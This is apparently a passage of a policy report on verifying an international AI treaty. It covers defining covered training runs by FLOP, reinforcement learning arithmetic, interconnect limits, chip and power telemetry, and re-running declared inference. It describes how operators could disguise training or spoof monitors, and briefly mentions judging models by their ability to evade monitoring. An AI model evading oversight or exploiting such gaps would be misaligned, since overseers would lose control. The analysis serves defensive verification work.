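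Scher and colleagues also favor concentrating chips in a few places, which they argue would make the chips easier to watch and to disable if a state breaks the agreement. MIRI's draft acknowledges a right to narrow military strikes in an emergency, after other measures have failed. Still, the draft does not require remote sites, for two reasons. Scher and colleagues expect that states could shut down most data centers without much harm to people nearby, and many data centers already stand near cities. They add that a different agreement might treat AI data centers as military facilities.

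Remoteness could also make inspection harder. One example in the draft would require that inspectors be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. Training runs don't need the empty land or sea that missile ranges need for safety, so the case for remoteness depends almost entirely on the possibility of attack.

Declaring the largest sites would give an attacker little new information about their locations. Cottier and Bye, for example, studied Horinger with commercial satellite images. The list would reveal more about which sites do the most important training. In a crisis, rivals who knew where the frontier training was might leave hospitals' and businesses' AI services alone. But they might also be tempted to strike early, especially if a country had only two or three declared sites and could lose its whole program in a day. That country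 would then have a strong reason to keep an undeclared site.

Requiring a minimum number of sites might reduce the temptation to attack them, as might an agreement not to attack any site that was open to inspectors. Neither would help much if a state believed its rival was about to train a decisive model at a declared site, in full compliance with the treaty. A limit on training would address that fear more directly than a rule about where training takes place.

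### Where governments stand in late 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but they have not announced limits on training. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the next meeting was due by November.

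According to the White House, the two governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it AI throughout. The difference hardly matters for a dialogue, but a treaty would need one agreed name for the technology it limits.

In November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement concerns how armed forces use AI, not where anyone trains it. Udinmwen notes that neither side has explained how it will work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

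MIRI concedes that governments do not yet have the political will for its agreement and suggests reaching it in stages. An early stage includes secure channels between senior officials and advance notice of major training runs. The September arrangement partly resembles the channels, but Berkowitz reports that it is still unclear what the two governments would notify each other about.

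## What counts as training

Governments that wanted to keep each other's major training runs at declared sites, or just to hear about them in advance, would first have to agree on what a training run is. A treaty could define it as:

- any computation that changes a model's weights
- a run that uses more than a set number of FLOP
- any work that produces a more capable model

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines training by changes to a model's weights and limits it by FLOP. Any process that optimizes a model's parameters, meaning its weights and a few similar numbers, counts as training, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play. Writing a better prompt does not count because it leaves the parameters unchanged. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they say nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training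 it. The ABM Treaty restricted both capability and testing. It banned giving other equipment ABM capability and testing it "in an ABM mode".

### The arithmetic of training and inference

Developers estimate computation from the number of parameters and the number of text tokens. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so developers count only these active parameters, written N.

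For a model with N active parameters, inference takes about 2N FLOP per token because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6N FLOP per token, of which 2N is for running the model and 4N is for working out how each weight should change. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Running the finished model takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Inference would match the computation used in training only after users had run 60 trillion tokens through the model, three times as many as it was trained on.

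These estimates leave out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. Very long answers therefore take more compute than the formula predicts.

The three definitions give different results for activities that might take place at an inference site:

| Activity | Does it change weights? | Is it a run above 10²⁵ FLOP? | Does it help produce a more capable model? |
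|---|---|---|---|
| Customer fine-tuning | Yes | Almost never | Usually for one kind of task |
| Reinforcement learning | Only in the update step | Depends on whether rollouts count | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data | No | Only if the treaty adds it to the later run | Yes, if somebody trains on it |
| Distillation | Yes, in the model that learns | Rarely | Yes, for the model that learns |
| Evaluation | No | No | Only if the results guide development |
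| Models that learn in use | Yes, repeatedly | Only if the treaty adds up the updates | Yes |
| AI agents doing AI research | Only when they train test models | Only if an experiment is very large | Yes, if the research succeeds |

### Any change to the weights

A ban on changing weights at inference sites is easy to state, but it would stop a lot of harmless business. Fine-tuning the example model on 10 million tokens of a hospital's own documents would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which eight H100 chips could do in about 25 minutes at half their top speed. That is less than a millionth of a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, but the hospital's cloud provider would still have to move the run to a declared site.

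The definition would also need careful wording because many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. A developer could argue that the model's own weights had not changed. Scher and colleagues' phrase about optimizing parameters would probably cover LoRA.

LoRA saves less computation than the small number of weights it trains suggests, because the chips still have to run the whole model. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) normally assumes that an update takes at least 85 percent of the computation of a full update, however few weights the developer trains.

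Models that keep learning after deployment would be the hardest to fit under this rule. If a model updated its weights from its conversations, every site that ran it would be a training site. A model that kept written notes and reread them could also improve with experience, but it would fall outside the definition because its weights stayed fixed.

### A run above a FLOP threshold

A threshold exempts the hospital, but it is hard to set. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply to the post notes that, because the claim covers only "most" of the models, the company's strongest ones may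 have used more. Under a treaty with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Anthropic could have trained the models below it at inference sites.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December that this threshold could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for regulating large developers, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, which could make the lower threshold obsolete too.

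The parties would also need rules for counting computation. Scher and colleagues count a low-precision operation as a full one, so a developer cannot reduce its total by switching to lower precision. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* warns that regulators often leave out distillation, synthetic data, reward models and the later training that teaches models to reason, although all of these can take significant computation.

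If the treaty counted a finished model's whole history whenever someone trained it further, the hospital's small job would be added to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of earlier training and become a covered run. If the count restarted at zero each time, a developer could split a large run into many small ones. A separate cumulative allowance for further training of a finished model would avoid both problems. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of older models could serve as this allowance, and is enough to fine-tune the example model on about 170 billion tokens.

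A cumulative count would also work for models that learn in use. If the example model learned from a billion tokens a day, it would take about 45 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. At a trillion tokens a day, it would take 17 days. The treaty would have to specify whether updates that separate copies make at different sites count toward one total, since a developer might later combine them.

### Any work that yields a more capable model

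A rule about capability comes closest to what worries governments, and it would cover every activity in the table that made a model stronger. But a developer often can't tell whether its work has made a model stronger until the work is finished. The rule could also cover collecting textbooks or designing a better chip.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been discussing what to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and most general stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts.

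Kaplan (2026), his counterpart at Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. Radar Digital gives examples from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The scores come from tests run with different settings, so small gaps may mean little.

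The companies' losses are not directly comparable either. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token and would make its models look closer to a shared limit.

Anthropic proposes to judge finished models by their capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to developing new systems. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. This approach might suit an agreement between companies, but a treaty inspector needs to know whether a training run is lawful while it is in progress. A FLOP threshold is a cruder measure, but a developer can estimate a run's total FLOP in advance, and an inspector can compare that estimate with the number of chips.

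### Synthetic data, distillation and evaluation

Synthetic data is text that a model generates through ordinary inference and a developer later uses for training. In distillation, a smaller student model learns from the outputs of a stronger teacher.

Suppose the example model is the teacher and generates a trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a student with 10 billion active parameters on those tokens takes another 6 × 10²² FLOP. More than three-quarters of the computation is inference, and the total is far below 10²⁵ FLOP even if the treaty counts both parts.

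Whether this matters depends on which danger the treaty is meant to reduce. A student model that remains less capable than its teacher does not advance the frontier, but it could learn a dangerous ability from the teacher while being cheaper to run and easier to copy.

Evaluation is hard to distinguish from reinforcement learning because both start with a developer giving a model tasks and scoring its attempts. The developer could run a million programming problems at an inference site, call this an evaluation, and train on the best attempts a month later. As with the SA-5 radar, the verifier would have to establish the purpose of an activity that looks the same whether it is for evaluation or training.

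Developers usually discard rollouts, the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, after each update. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) treats them as a second record, besides the weights, of what a model has learned. If that record is good enough, a developer who saved the rollouts could move some of the benefit of reinforcement learning between sites as text.

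### Reinforcement learning as mostly inference

When developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning, they often have it make several attempts at each task. After each update, the new weights go to the chips that generate the next batch of attempts. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) notes that these chips run the same software that companies use to serve customers.

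The formulas give a rough idea of how much of this is inference. If the model generates T tokens, generation takes 2NT FLOP. If the developer uses a share f of those tokens for updates, the updates take 6NfT. Generation's share of the total is therefore:

2NT / (2NT + 6NfT) = 1 / (1 + 3f)

When f is 1, the developer uses every token and generation takes 25 percent of the FLOP. When f is 0.1, it takes about 77 percent. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* divides the computation in a similar way but adds the cost of a reward model, which scores the attempts. If a reward model as large as the main one reads every generated token once, the inference share rises:

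| Share of tokens used for updates (f) | Generation alone | Generation and scoring by an equally large model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 87% |

The simple formula assumes that the same model generates the text and learns from it, and that each selected token goes into one update. If a developer used every token twice, generation would fall to about 14 percent. The formula also leaves out the compute needed to read the prompts, run any tools, and compare tokens across long texts.

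A developer may use only some of the tokens because many attempts teach the model nothing. One common method compares each attempt with the others at the same task. If all of them succeed or all fail, there is no difference to learn from, so the group uses computation without contributing to the update. Developers may also discard attempts that seem unlikely to help.

Most published measurements give generation's share of time rather than FLOP. In *History Rhymes* (2025), generation took 91 percent of the time for a mathematics model and 84 percent for a programming model, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation takes up to 70 percent of computing resources at the same maximum length. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier figures of about 70 to over 90 percent. In their own tests, which used shorter answers, they measured 49 percent, or 58 percent when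 the model reasoned at greater length.

These figures can be much higher than the FLOP shares because generation uses chips inefficiently. The model writes one token at a time, and the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. Chips that finish early may also have to wait for the longest answer. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their top speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning. If chips ran a tenth as fast during generation as during updates, generation would take 77 percent of the time even when f is 1 and generation uses only 25 percent of the FLOP.

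There is less evidence on how much of a frontier model's training is reinforcement learning. Pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of training computation when the European Union was drafting its AI Act, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* attributes 18 months of progress in OpenAI's flagship models to reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, because all of them used the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a post on Digital Applied's marketing blog, relays a disclosure by the software company Cursor that reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model used more computation than pretraining the base model.

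Composer is a specialized programming model, so it shows that reinforcement learning can become the larger part of training, but not that it usually does at the frontier. If reinforcement learning took half of a model's training computation, generation would account for between 13 percent (f = 1) and 38 percent (f = 0.1) of the total under the formula.

A treaty would have to specify whether rollouts count toward its threshold. Suppose the example model generates 50 trillion tokens in reinforcement learning and the developer trains on a tenth of them. Generating the rollouts takes 10²⁵ FLOP and the updates take 3 × 10²⁴. The run is above a threshold of 10²⁵ if rollouts count and well below it if they don't. Scher and colleagues' definition names reinforcement learning but does not mention rollouts separately, so a developer could argue for the lower figure.

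The best definition of a covered run would probably combine a compute threshold with a broad rule for what counts toward it. The total would include the compute used for updates, rollouts and any synthetic data made for the run, wherever the chips were. Small changes to finished models would fall under a separate allowance. Because inference sites could contribute to training done elsewhere, the verifier would need to know how the text a model wrote was later used.

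### Why confining training could still matter

Rollouts and synthetic data do not change a model until somebody trains on them. If large updates could happen only at declared sites, each new frontier model would have to come from one, and inspectors would have a chance to test it before it spread, without having to trace every token.

Pretraining is also the stage that depends least on generation. Pachocki argues that most other methods harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. If so, the parties could confine the source of progress to declared sites even if they lost track of some later refinements.

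OpenAI's data on 13 models give this some support. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. So pretraining is still improving quickly. But Radar Digital reports that measures of capability have not accelerated as much, and researchers disagree about why.

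Reinforcement learning may also become harder to do on a small scale. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) says that a full frontier version of this post-training is rapidly moving out of reach for groups without large resources. A state that wanted to do such training outside declared sites might therefore need a large facility.

### Capability gained through inference

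Confining training to declared sites is less effective if a model can become much more capable after it leaves them. Reasoning models often give better answers when they write out more intermediate steps, which doesn't change their weights. If the example model wrote 100,000 tokens instead of 1,000, an answer would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a hundred times more than before but a tiny fraction of the compute used in a training run.

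The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer answers. He estimates that a developer would need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data behind such estimates are limited and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast. Falling costs would still be a problem for a treaty, because they would soon let more inference sites reach the same capability.

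*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes models that keep improving when they use more computation on a task than they ever did in training. Tillman thinks this makes tests for dangerous capabilities much harder. Inspectors at a declared site might test a model with an hour of computation per task and find nothing alarming, and a user at an inference site might then give it a month's worth. The inspectors could test with more computation, but they could not know how much somebody would later be willing to use.

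According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A cap on the number of chips at inference sites would not by itself have stopped the growth that came from using each chip more efficiently.

AI agents that do AI research are the most serious case. At an inference site, they could read papers, write code and look for better training methods without changing any model's weights, except in small experiments. The result might be a short program that a developer then takes to a declared site. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind current language models, cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would improve training as much as expanding a declared site's capacity sevenfold.

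McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not get much larger. Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances frontier AI and would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Interviews would work less well if copies of a model did much of the research. A treaty that left inference unrestricted would allow models to do this research on any scale, as long as the large training runs that used the results took place at declared sites.

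## Whether network traffic shows that a site is training

Even with an agreed definition of a covered training run, a verifier would have to recognize one at an inference site, where the chips can also be used for training. The clearest sign found so far is the amount of data that passes between servers. Training a large model moves roughly 100,000 times as much data as inference does, though the experiment that best supports this used only four chips.

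### Why training moves more data

A developer who trains a large model usually runs many copies of it at once, each on its own group of chips. The copies work in repeated steps:

1. Each copy processes a different batch of text.
2. Each copy calculates a gradient for every weight, a number for how that weight should change to improve the result.
3. The groups send each other their gradients and average them.
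4. Every copy makes the same averaged change to its weights, and the next step begins.

The third step puts a heavy load on the network. There are as many gradients as weights, so every few seconds throughout the run, each group has to send and receive about as much data as the whole model contains.

Inference has no such step, because each copy of the model answers its own requests. The requests and answers are mostly text, which takes only about two bytes per token.

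Chips within a group exchange a lot of data during inference too, because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. The contrast with training therefore appears only in the traffic between groups, so a verifier has to measure traffic there.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, work out the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. They assume two bytes per gradient, ten seconds per training step, and an inference server with 72 chips that each handle 10,000 tokens per second:

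- **Training:** 671 billion × 2 bytes = 1.34 TB per step, which each group both sends and receives. Over ten seconds, that averages about 270 GB per second.
- **Inference:** 72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 1.4 MB per second.

They round these to 100 GB and 1 MB per second, which gives the 100,000-fold gap. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumptions. If each step took 100 seconds, training would still need almost 20,000 times as much traffic as inference.

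*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* had earlier estimated that, for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the rate of network traffic would be 1.5 million times as high in training as in inference. Each group of 128 chips would send 131 GB per second in training but receive only 85 KB per second in inference. The gap is larger than in the later estimate mainly because this one assumed an inference speed of about 310 tokens per second per chip, not 10,000. Inference traffic grows as inference gets faster, so a traffic limit that suited the servers of 2024 could slow inference on those of 2026.

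### From fixed sets to interconnect limits

Sarbakysh and Moskvin trace the idea of using this gap to a January 2024 working paper on export controls by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND. The paper discussed selling chips in "fixed sets", small groups of chips with fast connections to each other and no easy way to network with other chips. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* also lists fixed sets as a possible way to enforce export rules.

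A manufacturer has to build a fixed set that way, but in November 2024 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adapted the idea to chips already in data centers. The operator would keep the fast connections within each group of chips but send all traffic between groups through equipment that slows it down. Inspectors could check this equipment in person and by camera without seeing the operator's code, data or weights.

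The suggested interconnect limit for a group of 128 chips was 1 megabit per second (125 KB per second) in each direction. Ordinary training uses 131 GB per second, and the calculation assumed that better methods could cut this ten-thousandfold, to 13.1 MB per second. This limit is about a hundred times lower, so even training with those methods would take about a hundred times as long, but it would leave room for 85 KB per second of text.

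Developers can also train by splitting a model's layers among several groups, which pass intermediate results to each other. This needs less traffic than exchanging gradients, but still at least a thousand times as much as inference. At 125 KB per second, an example run would process 12.5 tokens per second, compared with 2.6 million per second in Meta's training of Llama.

An interconnect limit is more like the ABM Treaty's ban on rapid-reload launchers than its ban on testing "in an ABM mode", because the launcher ban applied regardless of what a country planned to do with the launchers. A verifier who trusted the equipment that enforces the limit would not have to judge what an operator was using its chips for.

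### The test of July 2026

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Their supervisor, Aaron Scher, had co-written the November 2024 report, so the test was not fully independent.

The training runs used two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Mixtral with 3.7 billion parameters, and each run was spread across both servers. The inference runs generated text with Llama 2 70B, images with Stable Diffusion XL, and five-second videos with Wan2.2.

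| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB per second |
| Low-communication training | Mostly none, with spikes of 150 to 200 MB per second |
| Text inference | About 10 KB per second |
| Image generation | Peaks near 700 KB per second |
| Video generation | Below 1 MB per second, with longer pauses between bursts |

They proposed a limit of 1 MB per second, plus an alert if more than 2 GB crossed in an hour.

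In the low-communication run, each server trained its own copy of the 8-billion-parameter model for 500 steps before the two exchanged updates. This cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The traffic spikes were still far higher than any during inference, and they triggered the alert.

A cap would affect that run differently from an alert. Through a link capped at 1 MB per second, the ordinary run's 10 TB would take about 116 days, while the low-communication run's 100 GB would take about 28 hours. The cap would therefore have made the ordinary run impractical but only delayed the low-communication one. A frontier model has to exchange much more data. A single set of gradients for DeepSeek-R1 would take more than two weeks to cross the same link.

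Some inference could also exceed the limit. The servers' image traffic peaked at 700 KB per second, when they were producing only one image every two seconds. If sustained, that rate would reach 2.5 GB in an hour and set off the alert. The researchers estimate that a 72-chip server needs 1.4 MB per second for text alone. They recommend setting limits according to the work a cluster does, but an operator would then have a reason to say that its cluster generates images, since that would allow it more bandwidth.

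Loading a model onto the chips also exceeds the limit. At 125 KB per second, Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days to load. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a physical switch that restores the fast connection occasionally, such as once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first sending the weights to a server the verifier trusts, which would check them and pass them on. The second option seems safer because the verifier would know what had crossed the link while it was open.

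Security was the weakest part of the prototype. The monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, and the researchers call it "trivially spoofable". It also took a reading only every 15 seconds and did not cover every network connection. A treaty would need traffic-limiting equipment that the operator could not alter. The engineering company Amodo has built a prototype that limits traffic at each tray of a server rack. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and radios. One suggested precaution is to put each group of chips in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

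It is uncertain how well the measurements apply to a frontier data center, where companies often spread one model over dozens of chips in many servers and speed up inference with techniques that the test left out. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also did not test small research experiments, which take up much of AI companies' computing, or other uses of AI chips such as weather simulation. The test is good evidence that training moves far more data than inference, but weaker evidence for any particular limit.

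Some kinds of training might also escape the interconnect limit. With LoRA, the groups have less to exchange, and reinforcement learning is largely inference, with rollouts that can leave a server as ordinary text. The researchers left both for future work. The limit also has no effect on training within one group of chips.

### How large an inference group can be

The size of the groups therefore matters as much as the limit on traffic between them. A group has to be large enough to run the biggest permitted model efficiently, but the larger it is, the more training it can do on its own.

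Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a design, not yet built or tested, that would use racks of 72 chips. One rack has 13.5 TB of fast memory, enough to run a model with 6 trillion parameters. Training takes more memory than inference because the chips must also store gradients and other working values. The company estimates that training a model ten times that size would take 480 TB, or about 36 racks, which would have to exchange data constantly over slow links.

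A router that both parties had approved would also send each request to a rack at random. This would make it hard for one rack to pass its results to the rack that needed them next.

The company estimates that the restrictions would multiply the chip-hours needed to train such a model by at least 350. An AI system produced the analysis behind this estimate. The multiple could fall to about 25 if the operator could choose which racks each router served, so the company wants auditors to assign the racks at random. The multiple would also be smaller for a model only twice as large as the permitted ones.

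Lucid Computing does not claim to prevent training that fits within a single rack. By its figures, one rack can perform about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in training, so it would take about 13 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, which is slow enough to be an obstacle. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty, would take only 40 days. A lower treaty threshold requires smaller groups of connected chips, and at some point the groups become too small to run the best models.

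The three proposals differ greatly in how much traffic they allow:

| Proposal | Chips in a group | Limit for the group | Limit per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 128 | 125 KB per second | About 1 KB per second |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 | 1 MB per second | 500 KB per second |
| Lucid Computing | 72 | 125 MB per second | About 1.7 MB per second |

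The lowest limit is based on text alone, while the highest allows for requests with many images, which the company estimates could take 30 to 60 MB per second for one rack. A company running the racks would also have to move web searches, code execution and other tools to machines outside them, so that only requests and answers crossed the limited link. Such a treaty would restrict how a company arranged its inference, but not how much it ran.

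### What better low-communication training would do

Researchers are trying to make groups of chips exchange updates less often and to make each update smaller. They have ordinary reasons, such as training one model on computers in different countries, so these methods would probably improve even if no state wanted to break a treaty.

Each improvement lowers the traffic that training needs, which narrows the gap between training and inference. The 13.1 MB per second that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allowed for advanced methods is about 150 times its figure for text inference, but only nine times the 1.4 MB per second of the faster server. It is also about a tenth of Lucid Computing's limit, so that limit might do little by itself against such training if each rack could hold the whole model. This is why the design depends so much on the model being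 too big for one rack.

There is less evidence that these methods work at the frontier. The assumption in the November 2024 report was based partly on models with about a billion parameters or fewer, and Lucid Computing puts the largest public runs of this type at about 10 billion. According to the report, the gap between gradients and tokens is unlikely to close, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that further advances may allow training below the limits.

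If the gap became too small, the parties could lower the limit until it began to slow inference, or make the groups smaller. They could also use network taps to examine the content of traffic instead of its volume, which Baker and colleagues treat as a separate layer of verification. A treaty should therefore let a technical body revise the limit regularly.

### What chip counters show

Other signals might reveal training even within a single group of chips, where an interconnect limit has no effect. Training produces a distinctive pattern of activity because the chips repeatedly calculate gradients and update the weights.

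In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) looked for this pattern in nine counters built into Nvidia chips. The counters measure things such as power, temperature and memory use once per second, without revealing the model or its data. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine types of chip, and used the recordings to train a classifier, a program that sorts such recordings into categories.

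The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time, but it mistook 3.06 percent of other work for training. If a verifier checked 1,000 chips doing other work every 30 seconds, the classifier would wrongly flag about 3,700 readings an hour.

A verifier could reduce these alarms by looking for a pattern across many chips over several days, because a covered run needs many chips working together. The classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of training spread over several chips, including training disguised in ways it had not seen before, though no test used more than eight chips. On single chips, it detected between 43 and 87 percent of the training with the hardest disguises.

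These figures assume that the readings are genuine. An operator controls the software that reads the counters and could send false numbers, so Rahman and Tajdari say their method needs chips with tamper-resistant counters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores measuring how quickly a chip computes and uses its memory. These measurements might indicate how busy the chip is even if the verifier trusts neither the chip nor its host computer.

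### What power and heat show

A sensor outside the chip avoids the problem of false counters. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. In five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. The weight update was especially easy to recognize because the chip briefly draws less power while it waits for its memory.

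They also tried four ways to disguise training. The classifier caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time, even when it had not seen that disguise before, but caught the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested two published classifiers on his own recordings from an H200. When a model was processing its prompts, one classifier always mislabeled the recording as training. The other made this mistake on only 2.4 percent of those recordings but completely missed a training run that shared the chip with inference. A classifier that is accurate on one set of recordings may therefore be less accurate on another.

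Kimpson's own method looks for any work the operator hasn't declared, rather than for training specifically. The verifier records the chip's current during each kind of declared work, and the monitor raises an alarm if the current stops resembling those recordings. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second recordings of hidden training, typically took three seconds to detect it in a continuous test, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

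Almost all of those 8.8 hours were idle time. The monitor was tested on less than half an hour of declared inference. It raised no false alarms in that time, but the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about six an hour. The test also used one chip and a very small model of 168 million parameters.

The first recordings are the weak point of the method. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle, so a verifier would notice that mistake. But if an operator ran some training while the verifier was recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. An alarm means only that the work was undeclared, and the operator would then have a chance to explain, as with a question in the SCC.

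A meter on a whole data center would be less intrusive than a sensor on each chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* relies on the site's power use rising and falling about once a second as the chips in a large training run compute and exchange data in unison. In simulations, a meter taking two or more readings per second detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

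The best disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way, with one false alarm per thousand. In small-scale tests, disguised training needed 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result. However, other equipment with a similar rhythm can set off the detector. The simulations also gave the main workload 90 percent of the computing power, so a smaller training run among a lot of inference would probably be harder to find.

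A verifier farther away can learn much less. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that a steady demand of 10 megawatts is not enough to identify a building as an AI data center, and that an operator can hide its demand by generating its own electricity. Measuring heat adds little to measuring power, because almost all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, and temperatures change too slowly to show each training step clearly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) list thermal cameras beside the racks as a possible sensor in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, but they measured only power.

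The researchers measured how much computation a power reading could rule out, rather than what kind of work it was. For Nvidia A100 chips, it could rule out very little. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format and the data, both of which the operator chooses, so an operator can use less energy on its declared work and use the energy saved for hidden work. In the worst case, the hidden work could equal 116 percent of the chip's capacity in the declared format, because work in a simpler number format runs faster. One schedule they tested hid at least 41 percent.

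If the verifier could also rerun the declared work under the same conditions, and the parties accepted further restrictions, the bound on the hidden share fell to 5.9 percent. At a site as large as Huawei's data center at Horinger, that share would still equal about 4,800 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 25 days.

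## Recording and re-running a site's declared inference

Re-running declared work can be the basis of a whole verification system, as well as a support for power sensors. The operator declares which models an inference site runs, and devices on the cables record what goes in and out. The verifier then picks some of the recorded answers at random and re-runs the declared model to check that it gives the same answers.

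If a recorded answer matches the re-run, it came from the declared model. Any mismatch needs an explanation, so the verifier doesn't have to recognize every form that training could take.

### From the cable to the result

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes the most complete design of this kind. The paper is a working draft published to attract criticism, and nobody has built the whole system.

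The design uses network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, and hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. Anyone with the same data gets the same hash, a change to one character gives a completely different one, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the data. The method has eight steps:

1. A request enters a group of chips through a cable with a tap on it, and the answer leaves the same way.
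2. The tap computes a hash for each stretch of traffic, without interpreting the contents.
3. The verifier and the operator both receive the hashes and store them. The traffic itself stays in the building.
4. The operator keeps the traffic, or enough information to reproduce it, and a list of what each stretch contains.
5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
6. The operator puts the matching traffic, the model's weights and the software settings into a sealed facility at the site.
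7. Computers there check that the traffic gives the stored hashes, then run the requests through the declared model again.
8. The facility releases a short result, such as a list of the hashes that passed.

The verifier holds the hashes before it chooses which records to check, so the operator can't replace an incriminating record with an innocent one. An operator that can't produce data matching a hash fails the check. If the data matches but re-running the model gives a different output, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, and the parties have to investigate.

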